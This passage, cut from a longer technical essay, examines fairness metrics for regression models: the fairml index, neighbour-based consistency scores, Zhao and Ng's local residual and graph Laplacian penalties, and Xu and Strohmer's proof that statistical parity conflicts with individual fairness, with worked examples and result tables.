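Replacing |yᵢ − yⱼ| with the decreasing weights of Berk and colleagues, or with any other weights for which the sum isn't zero, would give exactly the same result. If the ridge penalty cuts a coefficient from 10 to 3, the index is 0.09.

With two groups, the coefficient has a direct meaning. The stripped predictors average zero in each group, so the difference between the groups' average predictions comes entirely from Sα. In the unconstrained model, that difference equals the gap in average recorded outcomes. The index is therefore

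D = (gap in average predictions / gap in average recorded outcomes)².

If men earn $10 an hour more than women on average, and the model predicts $3 more, the index is 0.09. Because the index squares the differences, 0.09 means that 30% of the gap remains, not 9%. The formula no longer refers to pairs or similarity. It is the squared difference between group averages (the group penalty f₂ with equal weights) divided by its value in the unconstrained model.

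The same argument ties the index to the default bound on explained variance. Let R₀ be the share of prediction variance due to S in the unconstrained model, let r be the share in the constrained one, and let B be the variance of Uβ, which stays the same in a linear model. Rearranging the definition of the share gives

VAR(Sα₀) = B · R₀ / (1 − R₀) and VAR(Sα) = B · r / (1 − r).

Since VAR(Sα) is α² times the variance of S, dividing the second by the first gives

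D = r(1 − R₀) / [R₀(1 − r)].

If S accounts for 40% of the variance without a constraint and the analyst allows 5%, the index is 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.95) = 0.079. Individual fairness with a bound of 0.079 gives the same model as the package's version of statistical parity with a bound of 0.05.

That can cause trouble, because both settings use an argument called "unfairness" that runs from 0 to 1. We can rearrange the formula to find the share of variance that S may still explain when D is 0.05.

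| Share due to S without a constraint (R₀) | Share still allowed at D = 0.05 (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.40 | 0.032 |
| 0.85 | 0.221 |

In the first case, a bound of 0.05 on the index is about nine times stricter than the same bound on the variance share. In the last case, it allows S to account for more than a fifth of the variation in predictions. Without R₀, a reader can't tell which case a reported index of 0.05 comes from.

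### Several attributes

The cancellation also works with several attributes if they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In that case SᵀS, the table of products between the columns of S, is n times the identity matrix, where n is the number of people. The ridge coefficients are then

α = Sᵀy / (n + λ) = α₀ · n / (n + λ).

Every coefficient and every difference sᵢα − sⱼα shrinks by the same factor, k = n / (n + λ), so the index is k² whatever the weights are. For example, a penalty equal to the number of people (λ = n) halves each coefficient and gives an index of 0.25. The conversion formula with R₀ and r still holds, because VAR(Sα) also shrinks by a factor of k².

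Scutari and colleagues work out the penalty that meets a bound r in this case, but the formula they print appears to contain a slip. It squares the length of Sᵀy, written ‖Sᵀy‖, where the algebra gives the length itself:

λ = −n + ‖Sᵀy‖ / (c · √(r / (1 − r))),

where c² is the variance of Uβ. For the four workers with the changed scores, n is 4, ‖Sᵀy‖ is 4 and c is 1. At r = 0.05 this gives the penalty of 13.4 mentioned earlier, and the resulting share is indeed 0.05. The squared version would give 65.7 and shrink α far more than the bound requires. The slip doesn't affect the software, which finds λ by searching.

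Real attributes are usually correlated. Even a single attribute with more than two categories can produce correlated columns, because the software turns it into several columns. With three ethnic groups of equal size, the two resulting columns have a correlation of −0.5. The ridge penalty then shrinks some combinations of coefficients faster than others, so there is no longer a common factor and the weights affect the value of the index.

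The code uses the definition of fairness only to choose λ. Once λ is fixed, the software fits the same ridge regression under every definition, so all definitions select from the single path of models produced as λ rises from zero to infinity. For any linear model that the individual-fairness setting returns, some bound on explained variance returns the same model, however many attributes there are.

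This limits what an analyst can achieve with a custom definition. Scutari presents being able to supply one as a main advantage of the package, and shows how to average individual fairness and statistical parity with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. But averaging only leads to another point on the same path. Supplying the original pair penalty wouldn't help much either if the data resembled the example with Ben and Cal, where f₁ starts at 0.136 and never falls below about 0.107, so no ridge penalty could halve it. To get fairness as Berk and colleagues define it, an analyst has to include their penalty in the fitting itself, as they did.

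### Does the index stay between 0 and 1?

The index can't be negative, since it is a ratio of sums of non-negative terms. For the upper limit, Scutari and colleagues state that the sum reaches its maximum at the unconstrained coefficients, and Scutari adds that the constraint changes monotonically with the ridge penalty. Neither article proves these claims. Their evidence is a simulated example with three sensitive attributes, in which the index rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the constraint was relaxed.

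The claim holds in the cases above, where D is (α / α₀)² or k². It also holds with constant weights and correlated attributes, because the sum is then proportional to the variance of Sα, which always falls as a ridge penalty grows.

It doesn't hold for every weighting. Suppose there are two sensitive attributes, birthplace and native language, each with two equally common values coded 1 and −1. They match for 90% of people, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that Sᵀy / n = (1, 0.8). The unconstrained coefficients are then

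α₀ = (1, 0),

so birthplace has an effect and language has none once the model takes birthplace into account. A ridge penalty of 0.2n changes them to

α = (0.7, 0.2).

The sum of the two squared coefficients falls from 1 to 0.53, as it should. But two moderate coefficients add less to the penalty than one large one, so the penalty spreads the effect of birthplace over the two correlated attributes, and language now affects the predictions, which it didn't before.

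| The two people differ in | Squared difference in S parts, unconstrained | Squared difference with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace only | 4 | 1.96 |
| Language only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both, in the same direction | 4 | 3.24 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 4 | 1 |

The difference between people who share a birthplace but not a language rises from 0 to 0.16. A weighting that mostly counts such pairs will raise the ratio above 1. For instance, if these pairs had ten times the total weight of the pairs that differ in both attributes in the same direction, and all other pairs had zero weight, the ratio would be (10 × 0.16 + 3.24) / 4 = 1.21. If only the pairs that share a birthplace but not a language had any weight, the denominator would be zero.

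This is a fact about weightings in general, and it doesn't show that the ratio exceeds 1 with the weight |yᵢ − yⱼ|. In this example, that weight seems to lower the ratio. With constant weights the ratio is 0.754. If each person's outcome equalled the birthplace code, people with the same birthplace would have the same outcome and a weight of zero, and the index would be 0.747. Adding the same kind of random variation to everyone's outcome would give some weight to pairs that differ only in language, but on average less than to pairs that differ in birthplace. It is an open question whether some other data set could take the index above 1 with the software's own weight, since nobody has published a proof or a counterexample.

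The software would not report an error if the index exceeded 1, because the code in *R/fgrrm.R* checks that user-supplied measures lie between 0 and 1 but doesn't check the built-in ones. Logistic regression has a smaller problem of the same kind. If the analyst adds a ridge penalty on the ordinary predictors to prevent overfitting, the code still divides by a value from a model without that penalty, so a model with no fairness constraint may not score exactly 1.

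The search for λ also relies on the index falling steadily. The search minimizes the distance between the index and the bound, and if the index rose and fell, it could stop at a λ that is better than nearby values but not the best overall.

A value between 0 and 1 also doesn't prove that a custom measure runs in the right direction. One of Scutari's examples uses the p-value of a test for whether two groups' predictions have the same distribution. That p-value is close to 0 when the groups clearly differ, which the software would treat as nearly perfect fairness. With a bound of 0.05, a search based on it would accept the unconstrained model at the second step because the groups' predictions were so different. The software stores the final model's value alongside the bound, but in this case the two would agree. The analyst would have to look at the groups' predictions to notice the mistake.

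## Scores that compare each person with their neighbours

The fairml index gives one number for a whole model. With a single sensitive attribute, that number depends only on the groups' averages, so it can't show whether a particular person got an odd prediction. Neighbour scores show this by measuring how far the person's prediction is from the predictions for the people most like them.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced the *consistency score* for yes/no decisions. For each person it takes the k people with the most similar features, known as the k nearest neighbours, and compares the person's prediction with theirs:

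consistency = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |ŷᵢ − m(i)|,

where n is the number of people and m(i) is the average prediction of person i's neighbours. If everyone's prediction equals their neighbours' average, the score is 1.

The formula as printed in 2013 subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions instead of their average, which must be a mistake. If a lender approves everybody and k is 5, each prediction is 1, the neighbours' predictions add up to 5, and the printed formula gives a score of 0.2, even though the model treats everyone identically. An older documentation page for AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness, repeats the printed formula, while the current page uses the average.

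The formula also doesn't specify how to find the neighbours. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) describes the score as using Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each feature. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* uses straight-line distance with five neighbours. The two distances can pick different nearest neighbours. If one colleague differs from Ana by 3 units on each of two features, and another differs by 5 units on only one feature, the first is nearer in a straight line (4.2 against 5), but the second is nearer by Manhattan distance (5 against 6).

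Zemel and colleagues used the score to test a method that describes each person by their resemblance to a few prototypes and hides their group. On data about credit, income and hospital stays, the method's decisions were more consistent than those of three other methods. The hospital data came from a contest to predict how many days a patient would spend in hospital over a year, but Zemel and colleagues predicted only whether the patient would spend any. They therefore tested the score only on yes/no predictions, even where the original outcome was a number.

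### Why numbers need a scale

With yes/no predictions, ŷᵢ is 0 or 1, so the gap between ŷᵢ and the neighbours' average is the share of neighbours who got the opposite decision, and the score is always between 0 and 1. Predicted wages aren't limited to 0 and 1, so the score can be negative. If the average gap is $10 an hour, the score is −9, or −999 if the same wages are measured in cents.

The usual fix is to divide every gap by the range of the predictions, the highest minus the lowest. The neighbours' average can't fall outside that range, so each gap becomes a fraction between 0 and 1. The table shows this calculation for the four workers, with similarity measured by qualification score. Each worker's single nearest neighbour is their match in the other group, and using three neighbours compares each worker with all the others.

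| Model | Range of predictions | Average gap, k = 1 | Score, k = 1 | Average gap, k = 3 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

With one neighbour, the score ranks R first and doesn't distinguish P from Q, much like the pair penalty. With three, it ranks R last, even though R predicts every wage exactly. When everyone counts as a neighbour, the average gap measures only how spread out the predictions are. That spread is the same for all three models here, so R ranks last because its range is smaller. Using three neighbours out of three is an extreme case, but any k that is large for the data shifts the score in the same direction.

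Dividing by the range also makes the score very sensitive to one extreme prediction. For example, a firm of 1,000 workers with predicted wages from $10 to $40 an hour and an average gap of $10 has a score of 0.67. If the firm then hires an executive with a predicted wage of $310, the range grows from $30 to $300. The score rises to about 0.97, even after counting the executive's own large gap, although nobody else's prediction has changed.

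An analyst could instead divide by the range of the recorded outcomes. The divisor is then the same for every model, which makes models easier to compare on one data set, although predictions outside the recorded range could push the score below zero. Moving a model's predictions closer together can also raise its score. If we halve the distance of each of P's predictions from their average of 2.5, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If we divide by the range of the predictions, it stays at 0.67, because the gaps and the range shrink by the same factor. Outliers remain a problem with either divisor.

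Recommender systems raise the same issue. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026), Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues average the differences in how well a system serves pairs of users, weighting each difference by how similar the two users are. Their measure stays between 0 and 1 only if the underlying scores do. They also warn that real differences in fairness look negligible when a measure's values bunch together in practice, and one existing measure in their tests never exceeded 0.0052. A consistency score inflated by one executive has the same fault, since the scores of all the models under comparison end up close to 1.

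### The local residual

Zhao and Ng keep the idea of comparing a person with an average but change who goes into it. Everyone within a radius τ counts, however many or few they are, and closer people count for more. The weight of person j in the comparison for person i is

wᵢⱼ = exp(−γ · d(i, j)²) if d(i, j) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where γ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Dividing each weight by the total for person i gives shares pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The *local residual* is the person's prediction minus the weighted average:

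rᵢ = ŷᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ŷⱼ.

The fairness score for person i is the size of the residual, |rᵢ|. Zhao and Ng summarize a whole model by its *violation rate*, the share of people whose score exceeds some tolerance ε.

The average includes the person's own prediction, which makes some residuals smaller. With a radius of 1, Ana's average under model P covers Cal's prediction of 1 and her own prediction of 2. The average is 1.5, so her residual is 0.5, half the gap between the two predictions. For someone with nine equally close neighbours, the residual would be 90% of the gap between their prediction and the neighbours' average. People with few neighbours therefore look better treated than they are.

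| Worker | Group | Residual, P | Residual, Q | Residual, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Cal | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Dee | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The signs distinguish P from Q, which the consistency score couldn't do. Under P, everyone in group 1 is above their local average and everyone in group 2 is below it, while under Q each group has one person above and one below. But the violation rate ignores the signs, so it is the same for P and Q at every tolerance, 100% if ε is below 0.5 and zero otherwise.

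### What a small residual guarantees

A model that satisfies the local Lipschitz condition always has small residuals. Zhao and Ng prove this in a few lines. Suppose that any two people within the radius have predictions that differ by at most c · d(i, j), where c is the Lipschitz constant, written L earlier. Because the shares add up to 1, the residual is a weighted average of differences:

|rᵢ| = |Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)| ≤ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|.

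The inequality holds because differences of opposite sign can cancel on the left but not on the right. Only people within the radius have a positive share, so each remaining difference is at most c · τ. The weighted average of numbers no greater than c · τ is also no greater than c · τ, so

|rᵢ| ≤ c · τ for every person.

A residual of zero doesn't guarantee that the Lipschitz condition holds, because differences in opposite directions cancel. If someone gets a prediction of 5 and two equally similar neighbours get 4 and 6, the neighbours' average is 5 and the residual is zero. Yet the two differences of 1 could break the Lipschitz condition badly, for instance if all three people were nearly identical. Zhao and Ng give a more extreme case, with a predicted probability of 0.5 between neighbours at 0 and 1. The residual is again zero, but the average absolute difference from a neighbour is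 0.5.

Cancellation hides the inconsistency only in the middle person's residual. If the three people with 4, 5 and 6 are all neighbours of one another and count equally, their residuals are −1, 0 and 1, so the inconsistency still shows for the people with 4 and 6.

The residuals can all be zero only if people linked by chains of neighbours get identical predictions. In any such group, the person with the highest prediction can match their neighbours' average only if every neighbour has the same prediction, because none has a higher one. The same argument then applies to those neighbours, and to theirs, until it covers the whole group. Model R scores zero only because a radius of 1 splits the four workers into two separate pairs. With a radius of 2 and nearly equal weights, all four would be neighbours and R's residuals would be close to 1 in size. A low score is therefore a good sign only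 up to a point, since a score of zero among connected people who differ in relevant ways is a sign that the model has stopped distinguishing between them.

### Penalizing people or pairs

To train a fairer model, Zhao and Ng add the average squared residual to the usual error:

mean squared error + λ · (1/n) · Σ rᵢ².

The established alternative penalizes differences between pairs of neighbours:

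Σ wᵢⱼ (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)², summed over all pairs.

This sum is called a *graph Laplacian* penalty because it treats people as points in a network, or graph, with a link between any two within the radius. The graph Laplacian is a table with each person's total weight on the diagonal and the negatives of the link weights everywhere else. A person's link to themselves cancels out. The pair penalty f₁ has the same form, but its weights come from outcomes and it covers only cross pairs.

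For the three people with predictions of 4, 5 and 6, the pairs contribute 1, 1 and 4, a total of 6. The squared residuals add up to 2, with the middle person contributing nothing. The two penalties are closely related algebraically, since multiplying the predictions by the Laplacian matrix gives each person's residual times their total weight. Dividing by that total keeps a person with 500 neighbours from automatically dominating the residual penalty, whereas the same person appears in 500 separate terms of the pair penalty.

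### Salaries and insurance charges

Zhao and Ng tested both penalties on two regression problems, predicting the salaries of 10,000 employees and the medical insurance charges of 1,338 people. They trained small neural networks on 60% of each data set and kept 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The networks predicted the logarithm of each amount, so a residual of 0.05 means a gap of about 5%. Before measuring distances, Zhao and Ng removed the sensitive attributes and the main directions in which the groups' average features differed.

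Their neighbourhoods were hardly local. With the γ and τ they chose, someone at the edge of the radius still had 97.5% of the weight of an identical person, so the "similarity-weighted" average was practically a plain one. The radius of 5 was also wide, since a quarter of all pairs in the salary training set were less than 4.8 apart. If distances in the test set were similar, the average employee there was compared with at least 500 of the 2,000 others. This makes the residual closer to a measure of overall spread than its name suggests, as in the example with four workers and three neighbours.

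The table shows the salary results. Error is the root mean squared error, in the currency of the data. The last column is the average difference between the log predictions of linked people. Zhao and Ng report it as an independent check because differences of opposite sign can't cancel out.

| Penalty | λ | Error | Difference between linked people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,252 | 0.083 |
| Squared residuals | 0.3 | 5,097 | 0.074 |
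| Squared residuals | 1 | 5,586 | 0.063 |
| Graph Laplacian | 0.1 | 10,749 | 0.033 |
| Graph Laplacian, normalized | 0.1 | 5,546 | 0.078 |
| Graph Laplacian, normalized | 0.3 | 9,310 | 0.081 |

A light residual penalty improved both accuracy and consistency. At λ = 1, it removed about a quarter of the difference between linked people and increased error by 6%. The ordinary Laplacian removed 60% of the difference but doubled the error. The normalized Laplacian, which adjusts for how many neighbours people have, did worse than the residual penalty on both accuracy and consistency at λ = 0.3. This adjustment alone therefore doesn't explain the residual penalty's success.

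The comparison with the ordinary Laplacian is less conclusive than it looks. It used λ = 0.1 for the Laplacian, the smallest nonzero value tested, and the Laplacian's sum over pairs is on a much larger scale than the residual penalty. A smaller λ might have given as good a trade-off as the residual penalty, but nobody tried one. The insurance results have the same limitation. The Laplacian at λ = 0.1 gave an error of 11,978 and an average residual of 0.07, compared with 8,468 and 0.29 for the residual penalty at λ = 1. The residual penalty was more accurate there, but the Laplacian was more consistent.

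On the insurance data too, each of the 13 values of λ that Zhao and Ng tried for the residual penalty increased both consistency and error. At the highest λ, the average difference between linked people fell from 0.80 to 0.02. In money terms, the higher charge in a linked pair went from typically more than double the lower one to about 2% above it. The model may therefore no longer have distinguished between people who cost very different amounts to insure.

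Zhao and Ng also tried penalties that concentrate on the largest residuals, using the salary data and a tolerance of 0.05. At λ = 1, penalizing the average size of the residuals left 151 of the 2,000 test employees above the tolerance. Raising each residual to the fourth power before averaging left 44, and penalizing something close to the largest residual left 25. These last two penalties increased the average absolute error by 13% and 33% respectively, so bringing another hundred or so people within the tolerance made predictions noticeably worse for the employees as a whole.

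The salary and insurance figures each come from one random split of the data. Zhao and Ng repeated their experiments over five splits only for two small data sets on the time until an event. For these, they measured accuracy as the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. A strong residual penalty raised this share from 0.56 to 0.64 for released prisoners but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.54 for heart attack patients. Averaging over neighbours can remove noise, as it may have done for the prisoners, but it can also remove real differences in risk.

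### Incomes above $50,000

On the Adult data, Zhao and Ng compared their penalty with three other methods. SenSR and SenSeI are adversarial methods, which search for changes in a person's data that shouldn't matter and train the model so that they have little effect on its predictions. iFlipper changes some training labels so that similar people have similar labels. Zhao and Ng chose λ for the residual and Laplacian penalties so that the violation rate at a tolerance of 0.005, or half a percentage point of probability, was close to SenSeI's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of high and low earners that the model classifies correctly.

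| Method | Balanced accuracy | Violation rate, ε = 0.005 | Violation rate, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% | 48.1% |
| iFlipper (most accurate setting) | 75.8% | 55.6% | 66.4% |
| Graph Laplacian | 73.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Squared residuals, averaging probabilities | 73.7% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| Squared residuals, averaging log-odds | 73.5% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

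The two network-based penalties beat SenSeI on both accuracy and violations. This is partly because the violation rate counts large residuals, which the residual penalty is designed to shrink. The ordinary Laplacian performs almost as well, so on these data it makes little difference whether the penalty applies to people or to pairs.

Other figures for Adult show that large differences between linked people can remain even when the residual is small. At the strongest setting, the average residual fell by 81%, from 0.075 to 0.014, but the average difference between linked people fell by only 25%, from 0.26 to 0.20. Cancellation probably explains some of that gap, and some may also arise because people with many neighbours count more often in an average over pairs.

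### Different scores, different people

Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025), in *Beyond Consistency*, developed the older consistency score in another direction. According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, they object that averaging can hide unfairness to individuals and that the result is sensitive to the choice of metric. For example, an average of 0.9 could mean that everyone agrees with nine of their ten neighbours, or that 90% of people agree with all of theirs and 10% with none.

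Their approach gives each person a separate consistency value. For yes/no decisions, this is the share of the person's k nearest neighbours who got the same decision. Zhao and Ng describe two summaries of these values. The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose value reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. In the example, it would be 1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Balanced Conditioned Consistency averages the values but counts any below the threshold as zero, so with a threshold of 0.5, a person who got the same decision as 40% of their neighbours adds nothing.

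This measure and the residual mostly agree about whole models. As Zhao and Ng strengthened their penalty, the average share of five neighbours with the same decision rose from 0.89 to 0.95 on Adult and from 0.88 to 0.99 on COMPAS. The two measures agree much less about which individuals are treated inconsistently. Before any penalty, the rank correlation between their inconsistency scores was about 0.26 on Adult and −0.04 on COMPAS, so a COMPAS defendant with a high inconsistency score on one measure is no more likely than anyone else to have a high score on the other.

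One reason the two scores can disagree is that Waller and colleagues' measure uses decisions while the residual uses probabilities. Zhao and Ng describe a person in the Adult data with a predicted probability of 0.9999 of earning more than $50,000. All five neighbours got the same decision as this person, so the person's consistency was perfect, yet the person's residual was larger than that of 99.7% of people. Neighbours with probabilities of 0.6 would produce this pattern.

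They also give one example from each data set of the opposite pattern, low consistency with a tiny residual, and suggest that it can arise near the cut-off, where probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different decisions. That doesn't fit their Adult example very well, because the person's probability was 0.04 and all five neighbours got the opposite decision.

Zhao and Ng's other figures suggest a different cause. Someone with nobody else inside the radius is compared only with themselves, so their residual is exactly zero. Such people make up 1.49% of the Adult test set and 0.28% of the COMPAS test set. The residuals in the two examples rank in the lowest 0.01% and 0.14%, so if the same network produced both sets of figures, both residuals must be exactly zero, most likely because neither person had any neighbours. Waller and colleagues' measure still compared each of them with five people,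 because it uses the nearest five however far away they are.

### Nobody to compare with, or somebody else

A zero residual can therefore mean consistent treatment or no comparison at all. Zhao and Ng acknowledge this and recommend reporting *coverage*, the share of people with at least one neighbour besides themselves. Coverage was 99.8% for salaries and 100% for insurance, so the problem hardly affects those results, but it was only about 75% for the heart attack patients. If 15 of 100 such patients exceeded the tolerance and 25 had no neighbours, the violation rate would be 15% over everyone but 20% over the 75 with neighbours. Zhao and Ng report both rates.

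People without neighbours have unusual combinations of features, and they may be the very people for whom a model predicts badly. A wider radius would give them some neighbours, but on the salary data, widening it from the 5th to the 25th percentile of distances more than doubled the average residual and raised the error by 24%. Using the k nearest neighbours gives everyone someone to be compared with, but it compares unusual people with people who aren't much like them.

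A person's score also depends on who else is in the data. Under model P, Ana's residual is 0.5 and Cal's is −0.5. Suppose three more workers join group 1 with the same qualification as Ana and the same prediction of 2. The local average rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so Ana's residual falls to 0.2 and Cal's becomes −0.8. The model's predictions for Ana and Cal haven't changed, but Ana's now looks more normal and Cal's less so. If the three workers had instead joined group 2 and received Cal's prediction of 1, Ana's prediction would have looked more unusual than Cal's. The residual measures how far a prediction is from the average for similar people, whether or not that average is what they should get.

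If nobody in group 2 had a neighbour from group 1 within the radius, a model could subtract 1 from every prediction in group 2 without changing any residuals. Zhao and Ng therefore warn that a consistent model can still produce systematic disparities between groups.

In their experiments, the comparison population was the test set. An employer who scores applicants one at a time needs a fixed reference population instead, such as last year's applicants or the current staff. The same applicant with the same prediction may appear fairly treated when compared with one of these groups but not the other.

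## When equal treatment of groups forces unequal treatment of similar people

Zhao and Ng warn that a model can treat similar people consistently and still disadvantage a whole group. Making two groups equal can also mean treating similar people differently. Suppose a model trained for accuracy predicts wages of 1, 2 and 3 for the three members of group 1, and 2, 3 and 4 for the three members of group 2. The predictions average 2 for group 1 and 3 for group 2, so statistical parity fails.

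To restore it, the employer has to give both groups the same three predictions. To keep the average squared change as small as possible, the employer ranks the workers within each group and averages the two groups' predictions at each rank. The lowest predictions, 1 and 2, both become 1.5. The middle ones become 2.5 and the highest 3.5, so each prediction changes by 0.5.

But each group had one worker with a prediction of 2. The one in group 1 now gets 2.5 and the one in group 2 gets 1.5. The two workers whose predictions were both 3 also end up one unit apart. Ben's and Cal's predictions moved apart in the same way under fair ridge regression.

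Now suppose the employer requires that workers with equal predictions still get equal predictions after any adjustment. Leaving the predictions alone or adding the same amount to each would satisfy this, but the gap in averages would stay at 1. Let a, b, c and d be the new predictions for workers who had 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each group has one worker at 2 and one at 3, so b and c cancel, and the gap in averages is (d − a) / 3. It closes only if a = d, so the workers with the lowest and highest original predictions must get the same new prediction.

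| Original prediction | Group | Rank averaging | Equals stay equal | One prediction for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean squared change | | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

All three solutions satisfy statistical parity. "Equals stay equal" also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, if we measure distance by the original predictions. But its mean squared change is three times that of rank averaging, and it lifts the weakest worker above those who had 2 while dropping the strongest below those who had 3. If the employer also rules out such reversals, then a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d. Combined with a = d, this means everyone must get the same prediction. Parity and similar treatment can therefore both hold, but they conflict once the employer also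 wants predictions that are accurate, or at least in a sensible order.

If the original predictions equal the recorded wages, no method of achieving parity has a lower total error than rank averaging here. Zhao's lower bound on the sum of the two groups' mean squared errors is 0.5, and rank averaging gives exactly 0.25 + 0.25.

### No Lipschitz constant is large enough

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that the conflict is general. In their setting, an analyst has a model's predictions and knows everyone's group, but has no access to the features or outcomes. The analyst replaces each prediction ŷ with f(ŷ, s), where s is the person's group, and looks for the rule f that minimizes

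the average of (ŷ − f(ŷ, s))², with f(ŷ, s) independent of s.

For numerical predictions, the best rule is rank averaging weighted by group size. If group 1 made up a tenth of the workforce, with the same spread of predictions, the common values would be 1.9, 2.9 and 3.9. Group 1's predictions would rise by 0.9 and group 2's would fall by 0.1. The workers who had 2 would still end up one unit apart, at 2.9 in group 1 and 1.9 in group 2.

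The analyst can also move each prediction only a fraction t of the distance to its new value. Xu and Strohmer had shown earlier that these partial moves are also optimal, in that each makes the smallest squared change for the disparity that remains. They analyze only optimal rules because a constant prediction trivially satisfies both kinds of fairness.

Their stricter definition of individual fairness is a Lipschitz condition that holds whatever the two people's groups:

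|f(ŷᵢ, sᵢ) − f(ŷⱼ, sⱼ)| ≤ L · |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|, for every pair i and j.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the original predictions do not already satisfy statistical parity and that each group's rule covers every possible prediction. Under these assumptions, neither the optimal rule nor any partial step satisfies the condition, however large L is.

In the proof, the optimal rule keeps people in order within each group, so for numerical predictions the rule is an increasing function. A single increasing function can't turn two different distributions into the same one, so the two groups' rules must differ at some prediction. Two people from different groups who both have that prediction are at distance zero, so the condition requires equal treatment at any L, but the rules give them different numbers. Moving only part of the way to parity shrinks the difference but doesn't remove it. Moving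 1% of the way changes the predictions for the two workers who both had 2 to 2.005 and 1.995, which violates the condition.

The same argument applies to distances between features if the original model ignores group membership, because two people with identical features then start with the same prediction.

Without the assumption about coverage, the conflict can disappear. If group 1 had predictions of 1, 2 and 3 and group 2 had 11, 12 and 13, rank averaging would give both groups 6, 7 and 8. Nobody has a counterpart in the other group, and the result satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. Xu and Strohmer reply that a useful rule should handle anyone who might turn up, including people unlike those in the data. Real groups also usually overlap a good deal, and the conflict arises in the overlap.

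Adding random noise to the predictions doesn't help. If the noise averages zero, the two workers still have expected predictions of 2.5 and 1.5. If it has the same distribution for both workers, the distributions of their final predictions still differ.

The theorem does not establish how large the violations are. A difference of 0.01 between two equals breaks the condition just as a difference of 1 does, so the result follows partly from a definition that allows no difference, however small.

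### Allowing a gap between equals

Xu and Strohmer's looser definition has two thresholds, ε and δ:

if |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| < ε, then |f(ŷᵢ, sᵢ) − f(ŷⱼ, sⱼ)| < δ.

This resembles the threshold rule that Shah distinguishes from the Lipschitz condition. Two people with the same original prediction can receive different final predictions, as long as the difference is below δ.

Let A be the largest adjustment that the optimal rule makes to any prediction. Xu and Strohmer prove that the rule meets the looser definition if

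A ≤ (δ − ε) / 2.

If two people start less than ε apart and each moves by at most A, they end up less than ε + 2A apart. For the six workers, A is 0.5, so δ has to exceed ε by 1.

With a tighter tolerance, the analyst can make a fraction (δ − ε) / (2A) of the full adjustment. If δ exceeds ε by 0.3, that fraction is 30%. Group 1 moves up by 0.15, group 2 moves down by 0.15, and the gap in averages falls from 1 to 0.7. If δ equals ε, the formula allows no adjustment.

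Xu and Strohmer applied these formulas to the grades of 20,454 law students, white and non-white, and to crime rates in 1,994 communities. For a linear regression on the grades, A was 0.96, so a guarantee for full parity needs δ to exceed ε by 1.92. If the grades run from 0 to 4, two students with the same original prediction could end up almost half the scale apart, so the guarantee provides little individual fairness. The original model's predictions differ by at most 0.13 for students one unit apart in their features. After the adjustment, the guaranteed limit for such students is 2.04, nearly all of it due to parity.

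However, the guarantee is pessimistic. Xu and Strohmer's A is an upper bound calculated from the group averages and the most extreme prediction, while the root-mean-square adjustment is at most 0.27. Their charts show the part of the trade-off that the formula guarantees, but not how many pairs of students actually ended up too far apart, so the experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it.

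Xu and Strohmer trace the conflict to two ideas of who is similar. Rank averaging gives the same prediction to people at the same rank within their own groups, so the median woman gets the same prediction as the median man. Individual fairness, as they define it, compares people by their position in the whole population. Lahoti and colleagues' fairness graph can link people by rank within their groups, so a model that follows it could count as individually fair when people are compared within their groups but not when they are compared across the whole population.

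### How close the groups have to be

Dwork and colleagues asked how unequally two groups can be treated when the Lipschitz condition holds. The answer depends on the *earthmover distance*, the smallest average distance, under the similarity metric, that members of one group would have to move for their group to match the other. For the six workers, each member of group 1 moves up one unit, so the distance is 1.

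If yes/no decisions are made by lottery and satisfy the individual fairness condition, the gap between two groups' approval rates can't exceed the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the average distance between paired people when members of one group are matched with members of the other to make that average as small as possible. The approval probabilities in each pair differ by at most the distance between the two people, so averaging over the pairs gives the bound. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that satisfies the condition produces a gap equal to the earthmover distance.

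For numerical predictions, the same argument limits the gap between the groups' average predictions to L times the earthmover distance between the groups. The six workers' original predictions reach this limit at L = 1. The bound covers only averages, so a cut-off applied later to the predictions can still separate two groups whose averages are almost equal. Closeness under the metric therefore guarantees less in regression than it does for lotteries.

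Zhao also proves that an individually fair regression model's errors on the two groups differ by at most an amount that depends on the distance between the groups. Individual fairness can therefore be compatible with similar accuracy across groups even where it conflicts with statistical parity, but this guarantee, too, is weak when the groups are far apart.

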